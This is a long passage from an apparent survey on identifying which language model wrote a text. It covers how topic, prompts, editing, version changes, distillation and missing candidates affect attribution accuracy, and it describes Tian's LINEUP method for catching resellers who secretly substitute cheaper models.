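Deleting the subject words doesn't remove all of the subject's influence on a classifier. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a human author whose known texts are about theatre and so contain the letter pair "th" unusually often. A classifier that counts letter pairs will be more likely to attribute other texts about theatre or theory to that author. Function words can also depend on the subject. Wang describes a study of two Greek newspaper writers who both covered culture and politics, in which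 the subject significantly affected four of ten common function words. When the researchers kept only 22 measures that didn't vary with the subject, accuracy at identifying the subject fell from 79.5% to chance, but accuracy at identifying the writer fell only from 96% to 93%. Style can therefore be separated from subject, at least when each author has written about both subjects.

Researchers can measure the problem by swapping the writers' subjects between training and testing. *The Topic Confusion Task* (2021) proposes such a test; in the earlier example, A would now write about football and B about theatre. The more a feature depends on the subject, the more errors it causes. In a similar experiment on fan fiction that Wang describes, the accuracy of a classifier based on three-character sequences fell from 100% to 44.6%.

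Giving every model the same prompts prevents this error, because "stage" doesn't help identify a model when all the models write about theatre equally often. But the classifier can still learn differences that hold only for the subjects in the training data. For example, ChatGPT prefers "glucose" and Gemini prefers "sugar", which would help the classifier tell their texts about diabetes apart, but not their texts about tax law.

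Differences between prompts also obscure the differences between models. Modarres and colleagues showed this by turning each answer into a vector with the unchanged OpenAI encoder, then subtracting the average vector of all eight models' answers to the same prompt. The resulting vector represents how one model's answer differs from the others' answers. The subtraction raised accuracy from 66.0% to 83.8%. The method needs an answer from every candidate model to the same prompt, so an investigator could use it only if they knew the prompt.

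### Tests across prompt collections

Sun and colleagues tested their classifiers on new prompts, using answers from the small tuned versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. The prompts came from four collections: UltraChat, Cosmopedia's prompts for producing synthetic texts, and real users' requests from LmsysChat and WildChat. They trained one classifier on the answers to each collection and tested each classifier on all four. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with chance at 25%.

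| Test prompts | Trained on UltraChat | Trained on Cosmopedia | Trained on LmsysChat | Trained on WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | 98.9 | 99.8 | 97.2 | 99.1 |
| UltraChat | 96.3 | 95.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| WildChat | 92.4 | 94.9 | 92.0 | 95.7 |
| LmsysChat | 89.9 | 88.3 | 91.8 | 90.2 |

When the training and test collections differed, accuracy ranged from 88.3% to 99.1%. Training on a different collection lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on average and by at most 3.7. The choice of test collection affected accuracy more. All the classifiers scored at least 97% on Cosmopedia and below 92% on LmsysChat, including the one trained on LmsysChat.

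These collections are probably more alike than real uses are. All of them consist of requests to a chatbot, and the same versions of the models answered them under the same settings. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, so their usual phrases appear without random variation. A company's customer-service bot, by contrast, may have long instructions about tone, and many people ask a chatbot to improve a text they have already written. The test also left out the five commercial chatbots.

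Modarres and colleagues ran a harder test with eight models and four sets of about 200 prompts. They sampled the first two sets from the same source of open-ended requests, designed the third themselves and took the fourth from another general collection. They trained on three sets at a time and tested on the remaining one. Accuracy was 84.2% and 81.4% on the first two sets, and 68.6% and 67.9% on the other two, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Only the two lower figures measure accuracy on a new source, because the tests on the first two sets each had the other set from that source in the training data.

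Results on the researchers' own set varied enormously by task:

| Task | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Argument or advice | 95.3 |
| Creative writing | 87.8 |
| Explanation | 84.7 |
| Combining sources | 39.4 |
| Rewriting | 35.9 |

The average for the first three tasks is 89%, higher than on either paired set, so the other two tasks account for the whole drop. When a prompt supplies a text to rewrite, it also supplies much of the wording, so less of the wording comes from the model. An email that a person drafted and a chatbot polished should therefore be much harder to attribute than an essay the chatbot wrote from scratch.

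Other benchmarks differ on how much performance drops on a new type of text. In *OpenTuringBench* (2025), the best classifier trained on news reached a macro-F1 of 0.51 on essays. In Ko and colleagues' MAABench, fine-tuned encoders lost fewer than five points on the new domains. The benchmarks use different models and texts, which may explain the gap.

Classifiers are even less accurate on a language they weren't trained on. Modarres and colleagues had their eight models answer prompts translated into Chinese and Persian, and trained a classifier on the English answers without using word or character counts. It identified the correct model for 39.0% of the Chinese answers and 34.8% of the Persian ones. When trained on Persian and tested on English, the classifier was right only 19.7% of the time.

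### Length limits, formatting and editing

Users can also change a model's style by asking for a particular length or format. When Sun and colleagues instructed their four tuned models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0%. Asking for plain text lowered it to 91.4%. The researchers appear to have trained a new classifier on each set of altered answers, so these figures measure how much evidence of the model's identity remains in those answers. A classifier trained only on ordinary long answers could do worse on short ones, just as classifiers trained on original texts did worse on paraphrases.

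In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) studied how the prompt affects attribution when models edit human writing. They took 2,000 scientific abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and had models from four families revise them. One prompt was a short request for a revision, and the other was a longer set of instructions to act as a professional academic editor and follow rules on grammar, tone, vocabulary and concision.

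The models in the older group were GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. Those in the newer group were GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives the percentage accuracy in identifying which of the four models in a group wrote a text, where chance is 25%.

| Classifier | Older models, long prompt | Older models, short prompt | Newer models, long prompt | Newer models, short prompt |
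|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.6 | 73.1 | 63.0 | 65.5 |
| GPT-2 | 78.2 | 69.0 | 65.2 | 58.2 |
| T5 | 72.8 | 70.9 | 57.3 | 63.5 |

The long prompt raised accuracy by 5.5 points on average for the older models, perhaps because its rules led them to change more of the text. It made no consistent difference for the newer models. All the figures are slightly inflated because the team reports the best test score from several settings.

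Geng and colleagues suggest that the newer models are harder to tell apart because models are becoming more alike. Another possible reason is that newer models edit more lightly, since the abstracts they revised tended to share more words with the originals and so contained fewer words that the model chose. Modarres and colleagues' results also suggest that the task matters a great deal. By the rough rule for pairs, their score of 36% on rewriting with eight models corresponds to 86% accuracy for each pair of models, close to the 85% implied by the average score for the four newer models here. Yet the same eight models were easy to tell apart when they gave advice.

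An investigator usually doesn't know the prompt, so Geng and colleagues also trained classifiers on data from both prompts combined. They used seven classes: the human originals, three individual GPT models, and one class each for DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude, with several versions combined in each. LLM2vec reached 72.6% accuracy and the three smaller encoders reached 56.4% to 61.0%, compared with 14.3% for random guessing.

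LLM2vec's F1 was at least 0.80 for the human texts and for each GPT model, but 0.71 for Gemini, 0.55 for Claude and 0.49 for DeepSeek. Mixing the two prompts within a class can't alone explain the low scores, because the GPT classes mixed them too. Combining several versions of a model in one class probably lowered the scores more. LLM2vec also attributed 16% of the human abstracts to a model.

### Changed collection conditions and calibration

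The software that collects the answers can also leave traces in them. In *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, Żatuchin (2026) analysed 5,028 answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without web search, Grok, and the search-based chatbot Perplexity. The answers were about gifts, brands in various industries, and company reputations. The data came from studies by a company Żatuchin founded, which sells measurements of how brands appear in chatbots' answers.

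For the industry questions, a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off 83% of Gemini's answers in mid-sentence, but very few of the other models'. A classifier could have recognised Gemini by its unfinished sentences, so Żatuchin kept only the first 800 characters of every answer. Logistic regression on character sequences then identified the source of 97.8% of answers to prompts absent from training. Masking brand names and capitalised words made almost no difference. A classifier using only 24 statistics, mostly about formatting, reached 95.8% accuracy.

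Żatuchin then left whole groups of questions out of training, such as Valentine's gifts for a husband. Accuracy was 97.4% across all answers but averaged 88.0% across the sixteen groups. The classifier scored 100% on five large groups of industry questions, which raised the first figure, but between 60% and 77% on five small groups of Valentine's questions, where guessing would score 33%. It recognised all 50 of Gemini's Valentine's answers but only 15 of Grok's 50, and attributed most of Grok's other answers to GPT-5.2.

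Besides covering a different subject, the reputation questions were asked with web search switched on, most of their prompt templates asked for sources, and a different script collected the answers. When these questions were left out of training, the classifier recognised all 120 of Perplexity's answers to them and none of Grok's 120. It attributed 77 of Grok's answers to Perplexity, so the perfect score for Perplexity overstates how well the classifier can identify that system.

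Żatuchin notes that Grok's version may have changed, which can't be checked because the software didn't record it for the gift questions. The failure could also be due to topic, because in the remaining training data Grok had answered only gift questions and Perplexity only industry questions. The classifier could have learned to associate gifts with Grok, and questions about a company's reputation are much closer to the industry questions than to the gift questions.

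GPT-5.2 and Gemini had answered both gift and industry questions, which allowed a fairer test. Classifiers trained on one subject and tested on the other averaged 89.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

A new setting can also distort the probabilities that a classifier reports. A classifier is well calibrated if it is right 90% of the time when it reports a probability of 90%. To measure the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the predictions into groups by reported probability, here ten of them, and calculate

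ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b, N is the total number, and confidence_b is the group's average reported probability. If the average in a group is 95% but only 85% of its predictions are right, the gap is 0.10.

Żatuchin's classifier had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.032 on groups of questions included in its training and 0.042 on groups left out. The error was 0.096 when the classifier chose only between GPT-5.2 and Gemini on a new subject. Its reported probabilities then differed from its actual accuracy by about ten percentage points on average, and nothing in the output indicated this.

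### Conversations that another model began

A model's reply depends on the whole conversation so far, so it may take on the style of earlier answers written by another model. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, studied this effect because dishonest resellers of access to AI models could exploit it. A reseller could answer the first four turns with the expensive model the customer paid for, then switch to a cheaper one. Later turns cost the most because the whole conversation goes back to the model with every new message. In an eight-turn conversation, the switch would save 52% to 61% of the bill.

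Tian built eight-turn conversations from 200 real requests and scripted the user's later messages in advance so that every model received the same ones. The paid-for models were Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The substitutes included Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which are cheaper models from the same vendors, as well as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiniMax M3.

An LLM2vec classifier scored how likely the paid-for model was to have written each reply. It was trained on conversations that each had one model throughout. The test flagged a reply as a substitute's if its score was lower than about 95% of the paid-for model's scores. In practice, it flagged between 6% and 10% of the paid-for model's replies. The table shows the percentage of substitutes' replies that it flagged at the fifth turn.

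| Paid-for model and substitute | Substitute wrote every turn | Substitute took over at turn 5 | Took over, classifier retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, Haiku | 87 | 54 | 62 |
| Sonnet, DeepSeek | 97 | 72 | 83 |
| Sonnet, MiniMax | 97 | 55 | 55 |
| Sol, Luna | 97 | 94 | 96 |
| Sol, DeepSeek | 98 | 92 | 96 |
| Sol, MiniMax | 68 | 45 | 57 |

When DeepSeek replaced Sonnet partway through, detection fell from 97% to 72%. With Haiku, the cheaper model from Sonnet's vendor, it fell from 87% to 54%, so nearly half of Haiku's replies were mistaken for Sonnet's. Replies from Luna and DeepSeek were mistaken for Sol's much less often.

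Retraining the classifier on conversations in which the model was switched improved detection of DeepSeek, but improved detection of Haiku only slightly. Tian concludes that retraining fixes detection only for substitutes in the training data. The Sonnet results fit this conclusion, but detection of MiniMax in place of Sol rose from 45% to 57%, although MiniMax was not in the training data.

Tian altered the earlier answers to find out what the substitutes pick up from them, and measured the effect on the next reply. Across ten pairs of models, a substitute's score for being the paid-for model rose by 6.5 on a log-odds scale when its reply came after that model's answers, which multiplies the odds by nearly 700. When a third model reworded the earlier answers, the score dropped by 2.7 or 4.3, depending on which model reworded them.

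In another version, a third model rewrote the earlier answers in its own style, and the substitute's reply became more like the third model's writing. This is the best evidence that substitutes imitate the style of the earlier answers, because a general tendency to write differently after someone else's text would not explain a shift towards that particular style.

Only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-word sequences also occurred in the earlier turns, and masking them left the shift unchanged, so copying doesn't explain it. Formatting explains part of the shift, especially for cheaper models from the same vendor, where stripping the markdown from the earlier answers reduced it by 63%. Six turns after the switch, the shift was still 6.2, but it was only 1.5 when the user moved on to an unrelated task. It was smaller for two of the four pairs tested when real users' messages replaced the scripted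 ones.

A person who switches models during a conversation, with no intention of deceiving anyone, could cause the same errors.

### Comparison with fresh samples on the same history

Test questions avoid the problem of imitation, but they can wrongly flag a genuine model as a substitute. Tian asked models to flip a coin or choose a random number, which identified every substitute, even after a switch, because models differ in the answers they give most often. But a long conversation also changes the most common answers of a genuine model. When asked for a random digit, Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 3 in 94% of fresh conversations and 7 in 77% of long ones. When the test compared answers with those from fresh conversations, it wrongly flagged the genuine Sonnet in 28% of long conversations and the genuine Gemma in all of them.

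Both errors come from comparing a reply that depends on the conversation with reference replies that don't. Tian's remedy, LINEUP, generates the reference replies from the same conversation history. The auditor sends the conversation so far to the official model four times, scores the four new replies and the reseller's reply with the classifier, and ranks all five. If the reseller is honest, the same model wrote all five under the same conditions, so the reseller's reply is equally likely to take any rank. If the reseller has substituted another model, its reply will tend to rank last.

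Leaving ties aside, LINEUP turns the rank into a number

u = (k + V) / (m + 1)

where k is the number of reference replies that score lower than the reseller's, m is the number of reference replies, and V is a random number between 0 and 1. For an honest reseller, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With four reference replies, ranking last gives a u between 0 and 0.2.

An honest reseller's reply ranks last a fifth of the time, so a single turn is weak evidence. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, one turn can detect at most 25% of substitutes. LINEUP adds up −2 ln u over several turns. Over four turns, an honest reseller's total exceeds 15.5 only 5% of the time, so a total above that is evidence of a substitute. If the reseller's reply ranked last in all four turns, with a u of 0.1 each time, the total would be 18.4.

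In tests on Sonnet and Sol, LINEUP wrongly rejected 5.6% of 160 conversations with the claimed model and detected 81% of 240 conversations with a substitute. The detection rate was 78% when Haiku replaced Sonnet, 57% when MiniMax replaced Sol, and 97% for Sol's other two substitutes.

Much of the improvement comes from using four replies instead of one. On the same conversations, an ordinary threshold caught 55% of substitutes from one reply and 77% from four, with a 9% false-alarm rate for four. That threshold came from honest conversations of the same kind, collected at the same time, which auditors rarely have and LINEUP doesn't require. A variant that compares the replies' vectors instead of their scores caught every substitute with a 5% false-alarm rate, although Tian added this analysis after seeing the main results.

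The reference replies must be recent, because providers change how their models run. In an earlier trial, Tian collected them two to four days late, and LINEUP rejected 3 of 24 genuine Sonnet conversations. A reseller who knows the classifier can also generate several replies and send the most convincing one. In tests on open models, choosing the best of eight replies lowered detection from 90% to 78%.

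Checking four turns with LINEUP costs about $0.45 for Sonnet. The method also requires the full conversation and access to the official model, so it suits a customer who wants to check a reseller. Someone who has only one answer copied from a chat can't use it, and usually can't tell whether another model wrote the earlier turns.

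## Accuracy on new versions, sibling models and distilled models

Developers release new versions of their chatbots every few months. A classifier trained on an old version's text can recognise a new version only by stylistic features that have not changed. A similar problem arises with two sizes of the same release, and with a small model trained on a large model's answers.

### Old versions in training, new versions in testing

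Ko and colleagues released MAABench in October 2026 to measure how well classifiers work on new versions of models. It covers four versions of each of five model families. Classifiers are trained on the oldest version in each family, and the other three appear only in testing.

| Family | Training version | Test versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Claude | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 |
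| Gemini | 2.5 Flash | 3 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash |
| Mistral | Small 2501 | Small 3.1, Small 3.2, Small 2603 |
| Llama | 3 70B | 3.1 70B, 3.3 70B, 4 Scout |

The benchmark has six types of text. Classifiers train on news articles, encyclopedia entries, research abstracts and product reviews, while patent abstracts and forum questions appear only in the tests. Each prompt lists a few facts about a real text, such as a headline, and asks for continuous prose without headings, lists or markdown. Classifiers therefore have to rely mostly on wording and punctuation. The training set has about 30,000 texts from each family.

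The in-distribution test uses new texts, but of the same types and from the same model versions as the training data. The domain-shift test changes the text types, the version-shift test changes the model versions, and the joint-shift test changes both. The version-shift test uses the same prompts as the in-distribution test, so any loss of accuracy between the two must come from the change of models. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and chance is 20%.

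| Method | In-distribution | Domain shift | Version shift | Joint shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder | 99.6 | 95.0 | 72.0 | 65.3 |
| Statistical ensemble | 74.4 | 58.1 | 38.9 | 32.3 |
| ATLAS | 99.7 | 98.0 | 84.3 | 74.3 |

The fine-tuned encoder is LLM2vec with a classification layer, the method that Sun and colleagues used on five chatbots. It misattributed 0.4% of texts in the in-distribution test, 5% when tested on new types of text (domain shift) and 28% when tested on new model versions (version shift).

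The domain-shift test also changes the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The default system prompt only describes the task, but this test's prompts have the model write as a patent specialist or a member of an online question-and-answer community. The encoder's 4.5-point loss is the combined effect of both changes, which strengthens the contrast with the version-shift test.

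The statistical ensemble measures how predictable a text's words are to another model, Qwen2.5-7B, without considering which words they are. At each point in the text, Qwen ranks the possible next words by probability. If "sugar" follows "blood" in the text and was Qwen's most probable next word, it has rank 1. The ensemble's eight features include the average rank, the average log-probability of the words, Qwen's average uncertainty about the next word, and two scores designed for detecting machine-written text. A small neural network then predicts the model family from these features. Two models can write equally predictable prose in different words, which probably explains why the ensemble reached only 74.4% accuracy even on familiar versions.

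Ko and colleagues' method, ATLAS, models each family's writing separately and compares how probable a text is under each model. It was the most accurate method in every test, but it lost 2 points under domain shift alone, 15 under version shift alone and 25 under both, more than the two separate losses combined.

In many of its errors, ATLAS attributed other models' texts to Claude. Under version shift, it did so for 32.5% of Gemini's texts and 13.7% of GPT's. Under joint shift, the shares were 52.5% and 24.2%, so it attributed more of Gemini's texts to Claude than to Gemini. ATLAS still recognised over 92% of Claude's own texts, but its attributions to Claude became much less reliable. With equally many texts from each family, at most 68% of its attributions to Claude would be correct under version shift, and at most 57% under joint shift.

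The ages of the training versions may be part of the reason. Opus 4.6 came out in 2026, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came out in 2025. ATLAS may have learned to treat some habits of newer models as signs of Claude, much as Kumarage and Liu's classifier seems to have confused the difference between open and proprietary models with the difference between old and new ones. It's also possible that newer GPT and Gemini models actually write more like Claude.

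Ko and colleagues also found that accuracy fell for both ATLAS and another fine-tuned encoder as versions got further from the one used in training. On the newest GPT version, the two methods were within 1.5 points of each other, so ATLAS had lost most of its advantage. A classifier's accuracy on the latest release is therefore likely to be lower than the averages of 72% or 84% in the table.

Collecting more texts from old versions helps only a little. With 1,000 training texts per family, the fine-tuned encoder scored 95.4% on familiar versions and 60.0% on new ones. With thirty times as many, it scored 99.5% and 71.0% in the same training run. A thousand texts from a new version should therefore improve accuracy on that version more than tens of thousands from an old one, so regular retraining should need fairly little new data for anyone who knows that a new version exists.

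### Punctuation and phrases across releases

Punctuation can quickly stop being a useful clue. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes, which many readers associate with chatbots, in essays by twelve models. Most of the models wrote ten essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics, then ten more with an instruction to write flowing prose without markdown. The table gives some of the em dash rates per 1,000 words.

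| Model | No format instruction | Prose only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |

The rate of em dashes more than doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, then fell by 87% by GPT-5.4. A 200-word text by GPT-4.1 would contain about two em dashes, while most texts of that length by GPT-5.4 would contain none. Neither Llama model used any. A classifier that had learned to associate em dashes with GPT would treat their absence as evidence against GPT-5.4. Other habits last longer.

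Ten essays give only a rough rate. In a second set, GPT-5.4 used 0.75 em dashes per 1,000 words, about half the first figure. But GPT-4.1 used 11.5, so the difference between the two versions is far too large to be noise. The prompt can matter as much as the version. The instruction to write plain prose almost eliminated em dashes from Claude Opus 4.6's essays but barely changed their rate in GPT-4.1's.

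Freeburg attributes such differences mainly to the assistant stage of training. He notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged adjusting ChatGPT's use of em dashes in response to users' preferences. If developers correct the features that users complain about, the best-known signs of chatbot writing may be among the first to disappear.

The phrases that models overuse change too. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing firm Graphite, searched 10,000 articles by each of nine models for words and phrases that models use more often than people do. Only 45% of the words and phrases it found for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were common to both. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. OpenAI has since released a GPT-6.1 Sol, which suggests that Sol and Astra are separate product lines, so the change of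 version may explain only part of the difference.

### Sizes and releases within one family

Models from the same family are harder to tell apart than models from different companies. Sun and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen2.5 all together (59.8% accuracy, with chance at 25%) and in pairs, where chance is 50%. The table gives the pairwise accuracy in per cent, with sizes in billions of parameters.

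| | 14 | 32 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | 77.0 | 81.2 | 83.4 |
| **14** | | 63.1 | 85.5 |
| **32** | | | 84.8 |

Size doesn't fully explain these results. The classifier told the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models apart with 63.1% accuracy and the 32- and 72-billion ones with 84.8%, though the larger model in each pair is a little over twice the size of the smaller. Instruction tuning changed Qwen's writing more than size did. The classifier told the base version of the smallest model from the instruction-tuned version with 96.8% accuracy.

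Similarity between model sizes helps when the task is to name the family. Ko and colleagues also ran their methods on the OpenTuringBench collection, including a test that replaced Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with versions about ten times larger. The fine-tuned encoder's accuracy fell from 89.9% to 86.6%, and ATLAS's from 99.8% to 99.7%. Changing the size within a release therefore seems to reduce accuracy much less than changing the release, although only two of the seven families changed in this test.

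Modarres and colleagues tested pairs of related models with the same four kinds of features as in their eight-model test. Behavioural features are counts for length, layout, punctuation and repetition. Stylometric features are vocabulary measures and part-of-speech sequences. Lexical features are TF-IDF values for words and characters, and semantic features are vectors from the unchanged encoder. Four classifiers each used one kind of feature, and a fifth combined them all.

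Each classifier used logistic regression and about 800 answers from each model. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the pairs, with chance at 50%.

| Pair | Behavioural | Stylometric | Lexical | Semantic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3.1 70B | 55.4 | 58.3 | 59.0 | 55.4 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, 14B | 56.5 | 58.5 | 57.8 | 54.4 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 3.3 70B | 60.3 | 59.5 | 59.8 | 59.7 | 66.4 |
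| DeepSeek-V4 Flash, its 0731 update | 58.1 | 62.8 | 68.3 | 60.5 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Flash-Lite | 59.0 | 64.3 | 71.2 | 59.9 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 63.5 | 72.1 | 78.7 | 70.7 | 79.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4 | 69.7 | 69.9 | 77.3 | 79.5 | 82.9 |
| Mistral Small 2501, Small 3.2 | 74.3 | 86.1 | 94.2 | 90.9 | 94.4 |

Each figure can vary by about two points by chance, which makes many of the differences between neighbouring columns unreliable. Used alone, lexical features were usually the most accurate and behavioural features usually the least. Related models are apparently more alike in layout and length than in word choice.

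MAABench uses one model in the Mistral pair as the training version and the other as a test version. A classifier can tell the two apart 94% of the time, yet ATLAS attributed at least 76% of the texts by new Mistral versions to Mistral. Two versions can therefore differ clearly and still share enough features for a classifier to recognise the family.

Editing removes much of the difference between sibling models. After another model paraphrased the answers and the researchers removed the layout, punctuation, and opening and closing words, combined accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B was only 54.7%.

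Accuracy was much higher when the classifier could compare both models' answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the average vector for each prompt, as in the eight-model test, raised accuracy from 70.7% to 87.6% for the GPT pair and from 79.5% to 92.9% for the Claude pair. If the two answers' vectors are a and b, subtracting their average from the first leaves

a − (a + b)/2 = (a − b)/2

and the second becomes the same vector with the sign reversed. The classifier in effect receives both answers and only has to decide which model wrote which.

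The most closely related models in the study were altered copies of a single model. Modarres and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 1,200 maths problems at a time, then varied how much of the change they applied:

W(α) = W₀ + αΔW

Here W₀ is the original weights, ΔW is the change learned in training, and α is the strength of that change, from 0.05 to 1. All the copies then answered ordinary prompts. Averaged over all strengths, lexical features distinguished the altered copies from the original 60.2% of the time for Llama and 70.5% for Qwen. They distinguished copies at neighbouring strengths from each other only 51.5% and 56.5% of the time, respectively. Maths training had changed how the models wrote about other subjects, but small differences in the strength of the change were nearly undetectable.

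### Students and teachers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Two students of the same teacher can become hard to tell apart, as Llama and Gemma did after Sun and colleagues trained both on ChatGPT dialogues. Presumably both had learned to write like ChatGPT, although the experiment didn't compare either with ChatGPT.

A distilled student model can remain distinguishable from its teacher. Modarres and colleagues' combined features distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from its student Minitron 4B with 74.6% accuracy, Gemma 2 27B from the 2-billion-parameter student with 77.9%, and Mistral NeMo 12B from its student Minitron 8B with 99.6%.

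The near-perfect result for the Mistral pair may come from a fault in one model's answers. The behavioural features alone reached 99.4% accuracy, and 98.4% after the researchers removed layout and punctuation, which left these features little to measure except length and repetition. Accuracy dropped to 73.1% on paraphrases, although the paraphrasing instructions kept the length roughly the same. This would make sense if one model often repeated itself or produced garbled text, which a paraphraser would tend to repair.

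Identifying a student's teacher from several candidate models is a separate task, because the student only needs to resemble its teacher more than it resembles the others. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tested this for students trained to summarise, answer questions or follow instructions. Overlap in word sequences did not reliably identify the teacher, but the students' preferred sequences of part-of-speech tags resembled the teacher's. Students may therefore pick up a teacher's sentence patterns more consistently than its exact phrases.

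Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on six distilled models (students) whose developers name the teacher model. They retrained ATLAS with only GPT, Claude and Gemini as candidates and collected about 2,000 texts from each student. ATLAS rejects a text if none of the three candidates fits it better than an ordinary language model does. The table gives percentages of each student's texts.

| Student's base model | Teacher | Attributed to teacher's family | Rejected |
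|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | GPT-5.2 | 93.6 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5 | 87.3 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Claude Opus | 76.4 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.3 | 1.5 |

In all six cases, the classifier attributed more texts to the teacher's family than to any other. The two students built on Qwen3 8B provide the clearest evidence. The classifier identified the one trained on GPT's outputs as GPT and the one trained on Gemini's as Gemini, so their shared base model can't explain the result.

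These totals are based on 2,000 texts per student. From a single text, ATLAS identified the right family 82% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing. Four of the students had also learned from the exact versions ATLAS was trained on. Given how much accuracy ATLAS lost on new versions in MAABench, a student of a newer teacher could be harder to trace.

Some methods need more than a model's final answers. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes one that picked the right teacher from ten candidates for all seven students it tested. All seven had the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1, so the test didn't show whether the method could recognise others. The method also relied on R1's reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that the model writes before its answer, and got none of the seven right when only R1's final answers were available. Many proprietary models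 show users only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning, so the method would be of little use for finding their students.

### Models missing from the candidate list

All these tests assume that the candidate list includes the true source or teacher. Sun and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't. They trained a classifier on answers from five of six models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek and Microsoft's Phi-4) and gave it answers from the sixth, leaving out each model in turn.

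With Grok left out, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, whereas a random choice among the five candidates would have picked ChatGPT 20% of the time. The classifier also tended to attribute Claude's and Gemini's answers to ChatGPT. Averaging over many texts wouldn't correct such an error. Someone who tested a hundred of Grok's answers with this classifier would probably see around 83 attributed to ChatGPT and could easily take that as strong evidence that ChatGPT wrote them.

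A high reported probability wouldn't help either, because a closed-set classifier divides the whole 100% among the listed candidates. Suppose a text has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰ under a model of ChatGPT's writing, 10⁻²⁰³ under a model of Claude's and 10⁻¹⁵⁰ under a model of Grok's. If the list contains only ChatGPT and Claude, and both are equally likely beforehand, ChatGPT's probability is

10⁻²⁰⁰ / (10⁻²⁰⁰ + 10⁻²⁰³) ≈ 99.9%

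even though Grok explains the text far better. An encoder's scores have the same weakness. Adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they can't show that a text fits all the candidates badly.

A rejection rule like the one in ATLAS could in principle catch such texts. Ko and colleagues tested the three-family version of ATLAS on texts from fourteen models outside those families, none of which were candidates. The table gives the results for ten of them, in per cent.

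| Model | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.5 | 27.8 | 30.6 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.6 | 9.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 31.5 | 63.6 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.2 | 84.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Grok-4.7 | 92.2 | 7.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 14.8 | 85.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo | 6.2 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 56.4 | 43.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
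| Falcon3 7B | 40.6 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 68.2 |
| Granite 3.0 8B | 37.7 | 18.7 | 43.7 | 74.6 |

ATLAS rejected most of the texts by Falcon3 and Granite, two small models from 2024. For the other twelve models, including four from South Korea that the table omits, it rejected at most 1.5% of texts. So the rule would have missed nearly all the texts by the newer unlisted models. Ko and colleagues used the rule to study distillation and left open-set attribution to future work.

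Another option is to add a class for "other" models to the training data, as Dietrich did, but the classifier learns only the "other" models included in that class.

### Resemblance as evidence of distillation

Ko and colleagues describe the results for the newer models as resemblances and don't assume that any of these models learned from GPT, Claude or Gemini. But some of the results fit several public reports of distillation that Desai and colleagues list. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba, Moonshot (the developer of Kimi) and Zhipu (the developer of GLM) of distilling Claude, and ATLAS attributed most of the texts from Kimi-K2.6, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.7 to Claude. Elon Musk testified in court that xAI, the developer of Grok, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and ATLAS attributed most of Grok-4.7's texts to GPT.

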